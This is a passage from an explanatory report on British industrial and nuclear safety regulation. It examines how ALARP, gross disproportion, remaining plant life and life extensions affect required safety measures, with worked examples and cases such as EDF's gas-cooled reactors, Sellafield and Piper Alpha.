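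HSE also limits how an operator can use a cost-benefit analysis. The operator cannot use one to argue against relevant good practice unless it shows that its alternative is at least as effective, and cannot use one to justify "what is evidently poor engineering". If the safety system was good practice when the plant was designed, the £900,000 price is no defence. Taken literally, this rule would also stop the owner of a much older plant from relying on the price of a measure that became good practice only after the plant opened, yet HSE accepts elsewhere that such a measure may not be reasonably practicable on existing plant. The rule makes more sense when applied to builders that ignored the good practice of their day, but HSE's checklist does not make that distinction.

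The objection is weakest against an owner that met the standards of its time. That owner gained no unfair advantage, and making it pay £900,000 now cannot change a design decision from decades ago. It could still influence people designing plants today, because if regulators ignored the retrofit premium, designers would have a reason to leave space and connections for future safety measures. Under the present rules, a designer who makes later changes difficult gives the plant's future owner a better excuse for not making them. HSE partly addresses this by expecting designers to consider risks over the whole life of a project, but it does not reduce the cost an owner can count when the owner's own design made the retrofit expensive. An owner could also extend a plant's life a few years at a time, so that each extension looks too short to justify the measure.

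### The proposal to replace gross disproportion

The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's plan to make proportionality the test would change F, the disproportion factor in the formula. The Taskforce found that the nuclear industry in practice uses a factor of 10 for an installation at the Basic Safety Level, where risk becomes unacceptable, and 1 at the Basic Safety Objective, where it becomes broadly acceptable.

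The Taskforce argued that the case law is inconsistent. Early judges asked only whether the precautions were disproportionate to the risk, while later ones required gross disproportion. Lawyers disagree about whether the Supreme Court's criticism of the word "gross" in *Baker v Quantum Clothing* is binding. The Taskforce also noted that other countries do not use the concept of gross disproportion, and that the International Commission on Radiological Protection refers only to proportionate decisions.

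Under the proposed test, the dutyholder would consider the nature of the hazard, its likelihood, the harm it could do and to how many people, and the cost, time and difficulty of the measure. It would also consider any relevant policy guidance from ministers or the regulator, and whether the measure might prevent a desirable activity. The law firm Burges Salmon says this test is substantively the same as one it proposed to the Taskforce.

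The Taskforce's own cases suggest that regulators and companies apply the gross disproportion test too cautiously, but they do not show that the test itself is at fault. The Taskforce describes the alternatives that inspectors suggested for the boiling water reactor, including the 230-metre ramp, as grossly disproportionate, so the existing test should have ruled them out. In another case, the reactor's designers added expensive filters that cut emissions by one ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit, which would be hard to justify at any disproportion factor. The Atomic Weapons Establishment, which makes Britain's nuclear warheads, saved about £94 million and nine months on a new facility by arguing for proportionate earthquake protection under the present law. These cases all concern new designs, so they are not evidence that old plants have had to fit too many retrofits.

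The government had accepted all the recommendations in principle, but its detailed response, *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), is more cautious on this one. In the main text, published in March 2026, the government promises to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation for the nuclear industry, which suggests that the phrase will be kept. In the annex, it promises to clarify the legal definition of proportionality, taking the Taskforce's suggestions into account. It also promises not to reduce the protection of workers and the public. It planned to consult industry and trade unions in summer 2026 and to settle the changes before the end of the year.

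Progress on reform has been slow. The King's Speech announced a Nuclear Regulation Bill to carry out recommendations from the Taskforce (White & Case, *What proposed reforms could mean for new nuclear in the UK*, 2026). ONR consulted on its revised safety assessment principles from 27 July to 18 September and expected to publish the final version in December (nuclear-news, *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles*, 2026). In September, ONR and the Environment Agency sent the Chancellor their plans for speeding up nuclear projects (World Nuclear News, *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms*, 2026). But the think tank Centre for British Progress found significant progress on only 10 of the 47 recommendations, and some clarifications of risk definitions were more than 90 days late (Wangmo, *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory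 overhaul*, 2026). The government still aimed to finish the overhaul by the end of 2027 (Bradstock, *UK Races to Rewrite Nuclear Rules by 2027*, 2026). Until new regulations take effect, operators must keep applying the gross disproportion test.

Neither the Taskforce nor the government has proposed a number to replace 10. At a factor of 5, the owner of the old plant in the example could refuse the alarm, which costs 7.5 times its benefit, and the frequency of an explosion would stay at 1 in 10,000 a year. The new plant's full safety system would still pass when compared with no protection, because it costs 4.2 times its benefit. However, the designer could argue for the alarm instead, because moving from the alarm to the full system costs £240,000 and removes only £32,000 more harm. At a factor of 2, the full system would fail and the new plant would need only the alarm. Lowering the factor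 would therefore remove protection from the old plant first and then from the new one, so the gap between them could widen or narrow. If the government keeps its promise not to reduce protection, the new definition will have to keep the alarm compulsory, which means a factor of at least 7.5 at this level of risk.

The last consideration on the Taskforce's list, whether a measure might prevent a desirable activity, could matter more to owners of old plant than the factor. At present, an owner cannot refuse a retrofit on the grounds that its cost would force the plant to close. If the law included this consideration, the owner of a power station or a hospital supplier could make that argument. The government also plans to let ONR consider climate, national security and economic growth in its decisions. By the Taskforce's figures, a reactor of the kind under construction at Hinkley Point C could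 save 4.8 million tonnes of carbon a year, so a month's shutdown for a retrofit would lose about 400,000 tonnes of that saving. HSE's rules exclude that loss because it does not fall on the operator.

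## Remaining life and life extension

The owner of the plant whose explosion could kill ten people must be prepared to spend £18,000 on the safety system for each year of remaining life. That comes to £360,000 if the plant will run for 20 more years, but only £90,000 if it will close in five. The owner chooses the closing date and can often change it later, so a regulator has to ask for evidence of the date, as it would for the price of the equipment.

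Even an honest owner may not know when production will end. *Guidance on the Management of Ageing and Life Extension* (2012), which the offshore trade association Oil & Gas UK wrote for its members, defines the end of production as a planned date that operators can revise as their economic forecasts change. A platform may also stay in service longer because a new field nearby needs it as a hub.

The hazard may continue after production ends. Oil & Gas UK warns that dismantling a platform can take several more years of operation, during which the crew still needs cranes, power and safety equipment. In an article in *Offshore*, the lawyers Cooper and Brooker mention a likely five years. A platform with five years of production left could therefore have ten years in which better escape routes would protect people. Stopping work at a radioactive waste store does not remove the hazard at all.

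The time needed to put a measure in place also shortens its useful life. If a plant closes in eight years and a measure takes three years to design, buy and fit, the measure can reduce risk for only five years.

### ONR's conditions

ONR deals with this argument in an appendix to its October 2025 guide, under the heading "Residual facility life". ONR expects the remaining life to be short relative to the design life, but gives no ratio. The operator must keep monitoring and reviewing the plant, and must update its ALARP demonstration using current data and standards. The risk must also stay below the Basic Safety Levels. If ONR judges the risk intolerable, it expects the plant to stop operating unless there is no safer alternative.

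The last condition is that the end of life is "irrevocably fixed", typically no more than ten years ahead. ONR may then accept an argument based on remaining life, but it is not obliged to.

ONR's *Periodic Safety Review (PSR)* (2022), a guide for inspectors, gives a closure date that the operator has guaranteed in a letter to ONR as an example of a fixed date. Without a guarantee, the operator should assume at least ten more years of normal operation. For the plant with eight years left, this raises the ceiling for the safety system from £144,000 to at least £180,000. If the owner claimed that the plant would close in a year, the ceiling would still be at least £180,000 rather than £18,000, so the owner gains nothing by naming a very early date without guaranteeing it.

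The 2022 guide describes a narrower case than the 2025 one. Its example is a measure that would help only during normal operation and that the operator could not finish before the guaranteed shutdown. Omitting such a measure does not reduce safety, because the plant would shut down before the measure could help. The 2025 wording can also cover a measure that would have protected people for several years, which makes the guarantee of shutdown more important.

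ONR does not generally accept that a temporary rise in risk is justified just because it is short. It also typically rejects the argument that decommissioning should be delayed because discounting makes future costs look smaller. At the Treasury's 3.5% a year, a £100 million job put off for ten years has a present value of about £71 million, but the hazard remains for those ten years.

### Four short decisions or one long one

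Suppose the owner of the plant in the explosion example can add the safety system for £600,000 but plans to close the plant in ten years. The ceiling is £180,000, so the owner rejects the system. Ten years later, the owner extends the plant's life by another ten years, repeats the calculation and rejects the system again. After two more extensions with the same result, the plant has run for 40 years without the system. If the owner had assessed all 40 years at the start, the ceiling would have been £720,000 and the owner would have had to install the system.

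| Year of decision | Ceiling using the stated ten years | Years the plant will really run | Ceiling using the real remaining life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | £180,000 | 40 | £720,000 |
| 10 | £180,000 | 30 | £540,000 |
| 20 | £180,000 | 20 | £360,000 |
| 30 | £180,000 | 10 | £180,000 |

Over the 40 years, the chance of an explosion is about 1 in 250 without the system and 1 in 2,500 with it. The owner may have been honest throughout, because each calculation is correct for its stated closing date. The error comes from treating each of those dates as final.

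Discounting lowers the 40-year ceiling to about £538,000, so the £600,000 system exceeds it by about 11%, too little to justify refusing it. The contradiction still fully applies after discounting to a retrofit costing between about £166,000 and £538,000, which fails every ten-year test but passes the 40-year one.

A cheaper measure that makes sense for a plant about to close can make the problem worse, because it weakens the case for further protection if the plant stays open. The £60,000 alarm, which halves the risk, passes the first ten-year test because its ceiling is £100,000. Once the owner has fitted the alarm, the full system would remove only another 40% of the original risk, which supports spending of £8,000 a year. At the first extension, the ceiling for the system would therefore be £240,000, even if the owner admitted that the plant would run for another 30 years.

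Repeated changes to retirement dates have also affected maintenance and investment. In 2006 an RAF Nimrod, a maritime patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the independent review of the accident, said the ageing aircraft's out-of-service date was "regularly extended" (Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and Safety Cases*). According to Goff, Wilday and Holroyd (2015), in *Creeping Changes*, the shifting date disrupted planning, the supply of spares and long-term investment. They describe a similar pattern before the loss of the Space Shuttle Columbia in 2003. US policy alternated between treating the shuttle as about to retire and expecting at least 20 more years of use, and NASA delayed or deferred upgrades. Both accidents had many other causes, including staff cuts and a growing tolerance of known faults, so it is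 unclear whether a stable retirement date would have prevented either.

### Three remedies

One remedy is to use the plant's realistic remaining life instead of the date in the owner's plan. If extensions are uncertain, the calculation can use the expected life. With an even chance of a ten-year extension at each of the three decision points, the expected life would be 18.75 years and the ceiling £337,500, almost twice the ceiling for ten years. The owner would have to fit a £300,000 retrofit but could still refuse the £600,000 system, which would be required only if the chance of each extension were about 88% or more.

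An inspector could estimate how long a plant will run from the owner's investment plans, the condition of parts that the owner cannot replace, and what happened to similar plants. Relying on such an estimate might make the owner pay £300,000 for a system that then runs for ten years and prevents only £18,000 of expected harm. But decisions based on the formal closure date underestimate the harm a system would prevent whenever the plant runs past that date.

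Another remedy is to reconsider every rejected measure when the owner extends the plant's life, as the continuing ALARP duty already implies. But this does not recover the benefit lost in earlier years. In the table, the £600,000 system passes only at the first decision, and by year 10 it costs £60,000 more than the ceiling even with a correct forecast. The ALARP test covers what the owner can reasonably do now, so a regulator cannot simply add the benefit the measure would have brought in the past.

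A binding closure date avoids both problems because the plant will actually have a short life. But it can force a useful plant to close while it is still safe, and an owner whose plant has become more profitable will want the date lifted. If the regulator agrees, it should at least require the owner to reconsider all the measures it refused because of that date. ONR's default of ten more years does not replace these remedies. If the owner assumed exactly ten years at every decision, it would calculate £180,000 each time. The guide's words "at least" matter because they allow an inspector to insist on a longer period.

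### The periodic safety review

Licence Condition 15 requires nuclear operators to review and reassess their safety cases periodically. ONR expects a full review about every ten years, with the first within ten years of loading fuel into a new reactor. The condition does not specify this interval, but ONR considers it appropriate because standards, technology, staff and the plant are likely to change over a decade. ONR can demand an earlier review.

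Besides comparing the plant with modern standards, the operator checks on site that the safety case describes the plant accurately. It must also identify how parts are ageing and whether any will limit the plant's life. The review covers at least the next ten years in detail and, usually in less detail, the rest of the plant's life, including decommissioning. It therefore covers the years beyond the next closing date, which an assessment of a single ten-year extension would miss.

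The operator normally submits the review a year before ONR is due to decide whether it is adequate. ONR may examine it in detail or hardly at all, depending on the hazard and how much has changed. The operator should aim to finish all the improvements by the decision date. If that is not reasonably practicable, it has another two years, or longer with a strong reason such as a long wait for equipment. The operator can reject an improvement on the usual grounds of practicability and gross disproportion, or because the plant will close first.

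If the operator has still not carried out a recommendation from an earlier review, ONR expects "very strong ALARP arguments" for the delay. Operators should carry out smaller interim reviews, normally every one to three years, to check the combined effect of modifications and incidents. If a review is inadequate, ONR can order further work, require particular improvements or direct the operator to stop operations.

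Sometimes an operator cannot show that a plant will be safe for the next ten years, because the industry has not run plants that old before. ONR then expects a strategy that lasts until the guaranteed shutdown or the next review, whichever comes first. The operator must show that continued operation is ALARP, keep monitoring the plant, carry out any research it needs and plan for the worst case. It may also have to run the plant in a way that reduces the risk.

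### The advanced gas-cooled reactors

Britain's advanced gas-cooled reactors have this kind of problem. Each reactor's core is a stack of graphite bricks, which slow the neutrons and form the channels for the fuel and control rods. The bricks crack as they age, and severe cracking could distort the channels and obstruct the rods. S&P Global reports that graphite cracking is the main limit on the reactors' lives, and that the only known response is to reduce the affected reactor's output. Cracking has already closed some units early. No retrofit can repair the core, so its condition helps determine how many years of benefit every other safety measure at the station will provide.

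EDF, the French energy company, took over the seven stations in 2009, when all of them were due to close by 2023. Four are still generating. The closing date of two of these, Heysham 1 in Lancashire and Hartlepool on Teesside, has moved four times since the start of 2023:

| When EDF announced the date | Closing date | Time left at the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2023 | March 2024 | |
| 2023 | March 2026 | 2 to 3 years |
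| December 2024 | March 2027 | 2 years 3 months |
| September 2025 | March 2028 | 2 years 6 months |
| July 2026 | March 2030 | 3 years 8 months |

The first extension followed a review that EDF began after the war in Ukraine drove up energy prices, according to World Nuclear News' *EDF to extend Heysham 1 and Hartlepool for two extra years*. In December 2024, EDF added only one year because important inspections and safety case work were due in 2025. It added another year after that work went well. EDF announced its latest decision on 22 July 2026, after a review of the boilers, graphite cores, supply chain and staffing (World Nuclear News' *EDF extends life of UK's Heysham 1 and Hartlepool*).

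The board of the EDF company that holds the site licences sets these closing dates, independently of regulators and government. ONR decides whether the reactors may run, and EDF must have an adequate safety case throughout, whatever closing date it has announced. In World Nuclear News' *Life extensions announced for four UK plants*, EDF calls the dates forecasts and says that the actual ones will depend on regular graphite inspections and on how EDF and ONR interpret the results.

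After a review in 2021, EDF also brought forward the closure of the two youngest stations, Heysham 2 and Torness, to March 2028, as World Nuclear News' *Heysham 2 and Torness end dates brought forward by EDF* reported. In December 2024 it postponed their closure to March 2030, so all four stations now have the same closure date.

EDF says it will keep looking for further extensions, so its closure dates are forecasts and are not irrevocably fixed. Unless EDF guarantees a date to ONR, it does not meet ONR's condition for refusing an improvement on the grounds that the plant will soon close.

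Heysham 1 shows how much the assumed remaining life affects the spending a measure can justify. Suppose a hypothetical measure there justifies £18,000 for each remaining year. In January 2023, with closure due in March 2024, the limit would have been about £22,000. If the station runs until March 2030, the right figure was about £130,000. ONR's default of at least ten years would have given £180,000 or more, which is too high but much closer. The default works well here because the extensions have been short, but it would work less well for a plant that ran for another 40 years.

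EDF's extensions are also much shorter than the ten-year review cycle, so several can fall between two reviews. If EDF and ONR waited for the next periodic review to reconsider a rejected measure, the station could close first. An operator that follows ONR's guidance should instead reconsider the measure at the interim reviews or at the extension itself.

EDF has continued to invest in the stations despite their short remaining life. World Nuclear News' *EDF seeking maximum use of existing UK reactors* puts investment in the nuclear fleet at £8.6 billion so far, with more than £1.2 billion to follow in 2026–28. EDF counts 38 years of life extensions across the gas-cooled stations. The investment figures do not separate safety improvements from work that only keeps the stations generating, so they provide little evidence of how EDF has applied the ALARP test.

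Sizewell B, a pressurised water reactor that opened in 1995, was due to close in 2035. In July 2026 the government and EDF agreed terms for a 20-year extension, which would move its closure to 2055. With about 29 years left, the ceiling for the same hypothetical measure would be about £520,000. If EDF had planned the extension two years at a time, the first decision would have covered only 11 years, and the ceiling would have been less than £200,000.

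### Offshore installations and Key Programme 4

HSE found similar problems with planning in the North Sea. Its Key Programme 4 (KP4) examined how offshore operators managed ageing and life extension. An earlier programme, which ran from 2004 to 2007, had covered the maintenance of safety-critical equipment on nearly 100 installations, about 40% of the total. A presentation on the website of UKOPA (2025), an association of pipeline operators, reports that the infrastructure was in poor condition on more than half of them. Operators also had trouble clearing the maintenance backlog and judging when they could postpone maintenance.

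HSE launched KP4 in 2010, when many fixed platforms had passed their design life or soon would. It wanted to find out how operators controlled the risks of ageing and to make them think about ageing as a separate subject (SHP's *HSE's offshore inspection programme to target ageing structures* (2010)). Its inspectors examined operators' management systems onshore and offshore between 2011 and 2013 (HSE's *Ageing and life extension of offshore installations*). Energy Voice's *HSE reveal North Sea findings* counts 33 installations in the programme, while Cooper and Brooker count 33 inspections.

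About half of the UK's fixed platforms had reached or passed their design life, according to Energy Voice. HSE concluded that they could keep operating safely with proper maintenance, and that age alone was not a reliable sign of a platform's condition. Oil & Gas UK had made the same point by comparing two bridges over the Firth of Forth. The 1890 rail bridge was still in service after continual inspection and repair, while the 1964 road bridge was deteriorating under far more traffic than its designers had planned for.

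KP4 found good practice at many companies, but operators applied their knowledge of ageing inconsistently, and some had started their life-extension studies late. A late study reduces the protection that the ALARP test requires, because each improvement has fewer years in which to reduce risk. If an operator knows by year 20 that it will probably need its platform until year 40, but assesses improvements only in year 30, each one can provide at most 10 years of benefit instead of 20.

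The inspectors also found that operators made too little use of data trends to forecast equipment failures. HSE's *Benefits of data management and data trending* adds that the industry had not identified suitable leading indicators, meaning measurements that warn of a plant's future condition. An indicator of present condition can show that a valve works today, but the case for replacing it depends on whether it will still work in eight years.

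Operators also had inadequate plans for "creeping change", a build-up of small changes that nobody assesses because each one seems minor. Goff and colleagues, who worked at HSE's laboratory, give examples from the earlier programme. On one installation, the crew's shelter from fire and gas had corroded so badly that blocks were holding it up. On another, a scaffolding pole blocked a nozzle meant to spray a pressure vessel with water in a fire. An operator that uses its original risk estimate in such a case will understate the benefit of a retrofit, perhaps by more than the short remaining life reduces that benefit.

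Offshore operators must look for these changes more often than nuclear operators must carry out a full review. The safety case regulations in force during KP4 required a thorough review every five years, including a search for ageing that might limit the installation's life. Oil & Gas UK expects the review to confirm that the operator has identified and made the reasonably practicable improvements. When a component reaches the end of its planned service life, the operator can replace it, repair or upgrade it, or assess its condition to justify keeping it. Oil & Gas UK's example of the last option is a platform structure in which past inspections have found no significant deterioration. The association expects the operator to inspect the structure more closely from then on.

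## Whether old plant may lawfully run at risks new plant could not

British law allows an operator to run an old plant that is more dangerous than a new one if it has made every reasonably practicable improvement. Under the 1974 Act, an operator commits an offence by leaving out a measure it could reasonably have taken, but the Act sets no maximum level of risk for all plants. A regulator can still stop a plant whose risk is intolerable, even if the operator has broken no law.

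### The argument for lawfulness

Sections 2 and 3 of the Act put the same duty on every employer, regardless of when its plant was built. Neither an operator nor a prosecutor can therefore argue that a plant's age makes the test more lenient or stricter.

Nuclear inspectors weigh a facility's age as one of the facts under the ordinary test of reasonable practicability. In the 2014 edition of its Safety Assessment Principles, which inspectors use to judge safety cases, ONR tells them to take age into account when they decide how far a facility ought to satisfy the principles. The principles are mostly guidance, and ONR expects operators to meet them only so far as is reasonably practicable.

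The same test may require a measure in a new plant and not in an old one, because it depends on the circumstances. In 2011 the Court of Appeal ruled on two appeals, by Tangerine Confectionery and the waste company Veolia, against convictions under the 1974 Act. According to SHP Online's *Legislation and proportionality reckoning with risk*, the court held that what is reasonably practicable depends mainly on the degree of foreseeable risk, the gravity of the possible injury and the implications of the proposed way of avoiding it. Those implications are usually greater when the plant is already built.

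The Act entitles people who live beside the old plant to reasonably practicable protection, even if they bear more risk than people who live beside a new one. Judges took the same view of the earlier Factories Act 1961. An occupier had to make a workplace completely safe if that was reasonably practicable, and otherwise, in Lord Upjohn's words, "as safe so far as is reasonably practicable to a lower percentage". Two factories could reach different percentages and both comply. The UK Supreme Court's *Baker v Quantum Clothing Group Limited* (2011) quotes this passage alongside a 2008 ruling by the House of Lords that the 1974 Act does not aim to remove all risk.

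An old plant's higher residual risk is therefore lawful if the operator has taken every reasonably practicable measure. This condition is hard to meet because it allows no omissions. A plant ten times as dangerous as its modern equivalent may comply, and a new plant with half the risk of its competitors may break the law if its owner left out a cheap guard. A new plant could also lawfully run at the old plant's level of risk if no reasonably practicable measure would reduce it. This seldom happens, because a designer can usually include the missing measures at a modest cost.

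### Cost and rising risk

The operator's costs count for less as the risk rises. In the earlier example, the owner of the plant with 40 years left could only just refuse the £900,000 safety system, which cost 12.5 times its benefit.

Suppose corrosion then doubles the chance of an explosion from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 5,000 a year. The benefit doubles to £144,000, so the system now costs 6.25 times its benefit and the owner must install it. The risk to the most exposed neighbour is also now above the limit for members of the public, and an inspector would expect a factor higher than 10. For the plant with only eight years left, the system would still cost about 31 times its benefit, but its owner could not rely on that figure because cost is hardly a defence in the unacceptable region.

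### ONR's safety levels for new and existing plant

The 2014 edition, which ONR corrected in 2020, remains in force until ONR publishes its replacement. Under it, a new facility should at least keep its risks below every Basic Safety Level, but ONR accepts that an existing facility might not.

Some of these levels are also legal limits on radiation dose, such as 20 millisieverts a year for an employee who works with radiation. If doses exceed a legal limit, the operator must bring them back below it, whatever the age of its plant, and inspectors should consider enforcement. For the other levels, ONR tells inspectors to apply a "very high" degree of disproportion and to assume that further improvements are highly likely to be reasonably practicable. The operator must show that it has searched thoroughly for options, including by researching new ones.

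The operator may continue only if no reasonably practicable measure would reduce the risk in the short term. It then needs a plan to reduce the risk as soon as is reasonably practicable. Inspectors should also consider shutting the plant down or restricting its work. ONR warns them against arguing over refinements to the calculation, because a small change that brings an estimate below a target does not make an unsafe plant safe.

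In its 2026 consultation draft, ONR expects any installation, new or old, to meet the Basic Safety Levels. It has softened its instructions for plant that fails to meet them, although the expectation itself sounds stricter on old plant. ONR has removed the reference to "very high" disproportion and the assumption that improvements are likely to be reasonably practicable. It has kept the conditions on short-term measures and a longer-term plan, but now tells inspectors to consider a shutdown only if the operator does not meet those conditions. The consultation paper (ONR, 2026) does not mention these changes and describes the shorter text as a simplification. If ONR intends no change of policy, it could restore the missing words in the final edition.

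ONR also proposes to replace the Basic Safety Objectives, the lower boundaries, with "Regulatory Focus Levels". The objectives reflect modern standards, and ONR expects a new facility to aim for them where that is reasonably practicable. The new levels are not targets for operators. They mark the point below which inspectors should stop seeking improvements, and four of them are higher than the objectives they replace:

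| Measure | Basic Safety Level (2014) | Basic Safety Objective (2014) | Regulatory Focus Level (2026 draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly dose to an employee on site who does not work with radiation | 2 mSv | 0.1 mSv | 0.5 mSv |
| Yearly dose to a person off site | 1 mSv (legal limit) | 0.02 mSv | 0.1 mSv |
| Dose on site from a fault the design must withstand | 20 to 500 mSv, depending on frequency | 0.1 mSv | 0.5 mSv |
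| Dose off site from such a fault | 1 to 100 mSv, depending on frequency | 0.01 mSv | 0.1 mSv |
| Yearly risk of death from accidents | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |

An old plant might expose a neighbour to 0.08 millisieverts a year, which is four times the 2014 objective but below the proposed level. Under the draft, inspectors would no longer press its operator for improvements, although the legal duty would remain. ONR set the off-site level after considering existing facilities, modern designs and how accurately such small doses can be measured. New plants would lose the numerical aim that separated them from old ones. ONR plans to revise the risk framework again after a government panel of experts reports on the tolerability of nuclear risk.

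### Complying with the duty at an unacceptable risk

Suppose an operator has taken every reasonably practicable measure, but its plant still exposes a neighbour to a 1 in 5,000 chance of death each year, twice the limit for members of the public. The operator has met its ALARP duty, but ONR still expects it to stop running the plant unless there is no safer alternative.

To enforce this, ONR needs a power that does not depend on a breach of the ALARP duty, because its risk framework has no legal status. The Nuclear Installations Act 1965 allows it to attach conditions to a site licence in the interests of safety. Under section 22 of the 1974 Act, an inspector who believes an activity involves a risk of serious personal injury can also prohibit it without showing that anyone has broken the law, so an operator may have to close its plant even if it has committed no offence.

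Section 3 of the Act concerns how an employer conducts its undertaking, which suggests that the duty is to run the business safely, not to give it up. ONR's guidance likewise treats ALARP and tolerability as separate questions. One could argue, however, that closure counts as a safety measure, so an operator that has done everything reasonably practicable would never be running at an intolerable risk. An operator that kept running at such a risk would have refused a measure that removes most of it. The sacrifice would be the lost profit, which may be small for an old plant near the end of its life.

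When ONR decides what to do, it can consider the operator's record, the wider public interest, the protection of vulnerable groups and any effect on risks elsewhere, as well as legal compliance. For example, it could consider whether closing one facility would increase the danger at another. ONR says it has no authority to weigh national defence, decarbonisation or the electricity supply, so at present the owner of an old power station cannot justify an intolerable risk by arguing that the country needs its electricity. The government's plan to let ONR consider climate and national security could change this.

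### Time to meet a higher standard

An operator that complies today may fall short when the standard rises. HSE notes that the courts have given little guidance on what ALARP means, but *Baker v Quantum Clothing* shows how they may decide when an employer should have met the higher standard.

Mrs Baker worked in a clothing factory in Sutton in Ashfield, Nottinghamshire, from 1971. Until 1989 the noise there averaged about 85 decibels over an eight-hour day, and it slightly damaged her hearing. A 1972 government code of practice recommended a limit of 90 decibels. An increase of 3 decibels doubles the sound energy, so the code allowed about three times as much as she received. She sued for negligence and under the Factories Act 1961, which required employers to make workplaces safe so far as was reasonably practicable.

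The trial judge dismissed her claim. The Court of Appeal reversed that decision and awarded her two-thirds of £5,000, holding that a workplace that harms someone is unsafe whatever people believed at the time. In 2011 the UK Supreme Court restored the trial judge's decision by three votes to two. The majority held that a reasonable employer could rely on the official code until 1988, when a consultation document made a proposed lower European limit generally known. Employers then had two years to introduce protection, until the start of 1990, when new noise regulations came into force.

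The courts disagreed about both when employers should have known of the danger and how quickly they should have acted:

| Ruling | Employers knew or should have known | Time to act | Liable from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supreme Court majority, average employer | 1988 | 2 years | January 1990 |
| Supreme Court majority, better-informed employers | Start of 1983 | 2 years | Start of 1985 |
| Court of Appeal, under the Factories Act | Late 1976 or early 1977 | 6 to 9 months | January 1978 |

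The two dissenting justices agreed with the Court of Appeal that employers were liable under the Factories Act from 1978. In their view, employers should have known by 1976 that 90 decibels was too high for some workers, and ear protection was not unduly expensive.

The majority judged safety by the knowledge and standards at the time of the alleged breach. This protects owners from being held to standards that did not yet exist, but it does not fix the standard at the year a plant opened. The knitting companies had to protect their workers by 1990, however old their factories were.

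The court thought two years was a reasonable time for employers to bring in a programme of hearing protection, but the ruling does not give every operator the same period. A blast wall could reasonably take longer, and a cheap alarm much less.

Making better-informed employers liable from an earlier date could discourage companies from studying their own risks. The law limits this incentive by requiring employers to keep reasonably up to date. But a court will be slow to blame an employer for "not ploughing a lone furrow", a phrase the UK Supreme Court quoted from an earlier judgment on noise. The operator of a major hazard site, with its own safety engineers, would find it hard to claim only average knowledge.

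*Baker* was a civil claim concerning an older statute, so it does not settle how a criminal court must apply the 1974 Act. However, Lord Mance, who gave the lead judgment, thought it would be strange if the older, narrower duty were stricter than the one that replaced it. A criminal court would therefore probably also judge safety by the standards of the time.

### The remark about gross disproportion

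*Baker* is also the source of the "unjustified gloss" remark about gross disproportion, but the outcome does not appear to have depended on it. The majority found for the employers on the ground that the employers had followed an official standard that reasonable employers accepted at the time. That reasoning holds whether the cost of a measure must exceed its benefit slightly or grossly. The UK Supreme Court also does not mention the remark in the summary it published with the judgment. Both points support the lawyers who regard the remark as persuasive but not binding.

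SHP Online notes that Lord Oaksey and other earlier judges asked only whether the burden was disproportionate. The Court of Appeal could have settled the matter in the Tangerine and Veolia appeals, which it decided after *Baker*, but it said nothing about the test except to list the relevant circumstances. ONR still applies the stricter test from *Edwards*.

### Sellafield's legacy ponds and silos

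The rule that a plant must stop operating if its risk is intolerable is little help at Sellafield, a nuclear site on the Cumbrian coast. Between the late 1940s and the 1960s, its operators built two ponds and two silos to hold used reactor fuel and the metal casings stripped from it, with little provision for emptying them. The structures have deteriorated, and one silo has leaked radioactive water into the ground.

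A reactor becomes much less dangerous after it shuts down, but an order to stop operating would not remove the danger at the ponds and silos, which comes from the stored waste. Leaving the waste in place means relying on ageing concrete for longer, but emptying the buildings disturbs corroded waste in structures not designed for the work, which can raise the risk for years before lowering it.

The exception for plant with "no safer alternative" fits these buildings, but the argument from a short remaining life does not. Under the 2014 principles, the facility's "unavoidable necessary life" replaces ONR's ten-year default if it is longer. A pond's necessary life lasts until it is empty, so if emptying it will take 25 years, the operator must value a safety measure over 25 years.

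Invented figures show how the length of the assessment can change the decision. Suppose a silo has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious release each year. Emptying it takes ten years, during which the yearly chance is 3 in 10,000, and removes the danger afterwards. Better equipment would halve the risk of emptying it. The table gives the approximate chance of a release, in parts per 10,000:

| Choice | Over the first 10 years | Over 50 years |
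|---|---|---|
| Leave the waste where it is | 10 | 50 |
| Empty the silo now | 30 | 30 |
| Wait 5 years for better equipment, then empty it | 12.5 | 20 |
| Wait 20 years for better equipment, then empty it | 10 | 35 |

An operator that looked only ten years ahead would leave the waste alone, which is the most dangerous choice over 50 years. Waiting five years for better equipment is worthwhile, but waiting 20 years is worse than starting now with the existing equipment. The case for delay is even weaker if corrosion makes the silo more dangerous each year.

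ONR expects operators to compare the risks of decommissioning with those of doing nothing, and to protect future generations as well as the present one. At Sellafield this may mean that workers accept more risk now so that other people face less later. The operator must still keep the workers' risk ALARP and their radiation dose within legal limits.

The 2014 principles allow risk to exceed a Basic Safety Level for a short period in special circumstances, such as decommissioning that will make a site safer. The operator must justify the period in advance, keep it as short as is reasonably practicable, and have a way to recover control if the work goes wrong. In the 2026 draft, ONR also warns inspectors to be cautious if an operator repeatedly extends the period because it has failed to finish the work.

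Lack of money is no defence at Sellafield either, but ONR accepts that setting priorities and having the means to carry out the work can sometimes count as part of the "time" or "trouble" of a measure. If Sellafield had enough specialists to empty only one silo at a time, it could argue for emptying the more dangerous one first. It would still need to do whatever was reasonably practicable to make the other safer in the meantime.

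## North Sea platforms after Piper Alpha

On the night of 6 July 1988, explosions and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform about 125 miles north-east of Aberdeen, and killed 167 people. More than 200 other installations were operating in British waters. The government made one safety measure compulsory for all of them by a fixed date, but for most other measures it required each operator to show that its own platform met the ALARP test.

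### How the pipelines fed the fire

Sylvester-Evans (1990), in *"Background" to the Piper Alpha Tragedy*, traces the disaster to an explosion of perhaps only 45 kilograms of flammable vapour at about 22:00. His firm investigated the accident for the public inquiry. The explosion broke through walls that could resist fire but not blast, damaged the control room and started an oil fire. The platform's four pipelines held far more fuel:

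| Pipeline | Length | Contents | When its riser failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas from the Tartan platform | 11.5 miles | 450 tonnes | 22:20 |
| Gas to the MCP-01 platform | 33.5 miles | 1,280 tonnes | About 22:50 |
| Gas to and from the Claymore platform | 21.5 miles | 260 tonnes | 23:00 to 23:30 |
| Oil to the Flotta terminal | 127 miles | About 70,000 tonnes | 23:00 to 23:30 |

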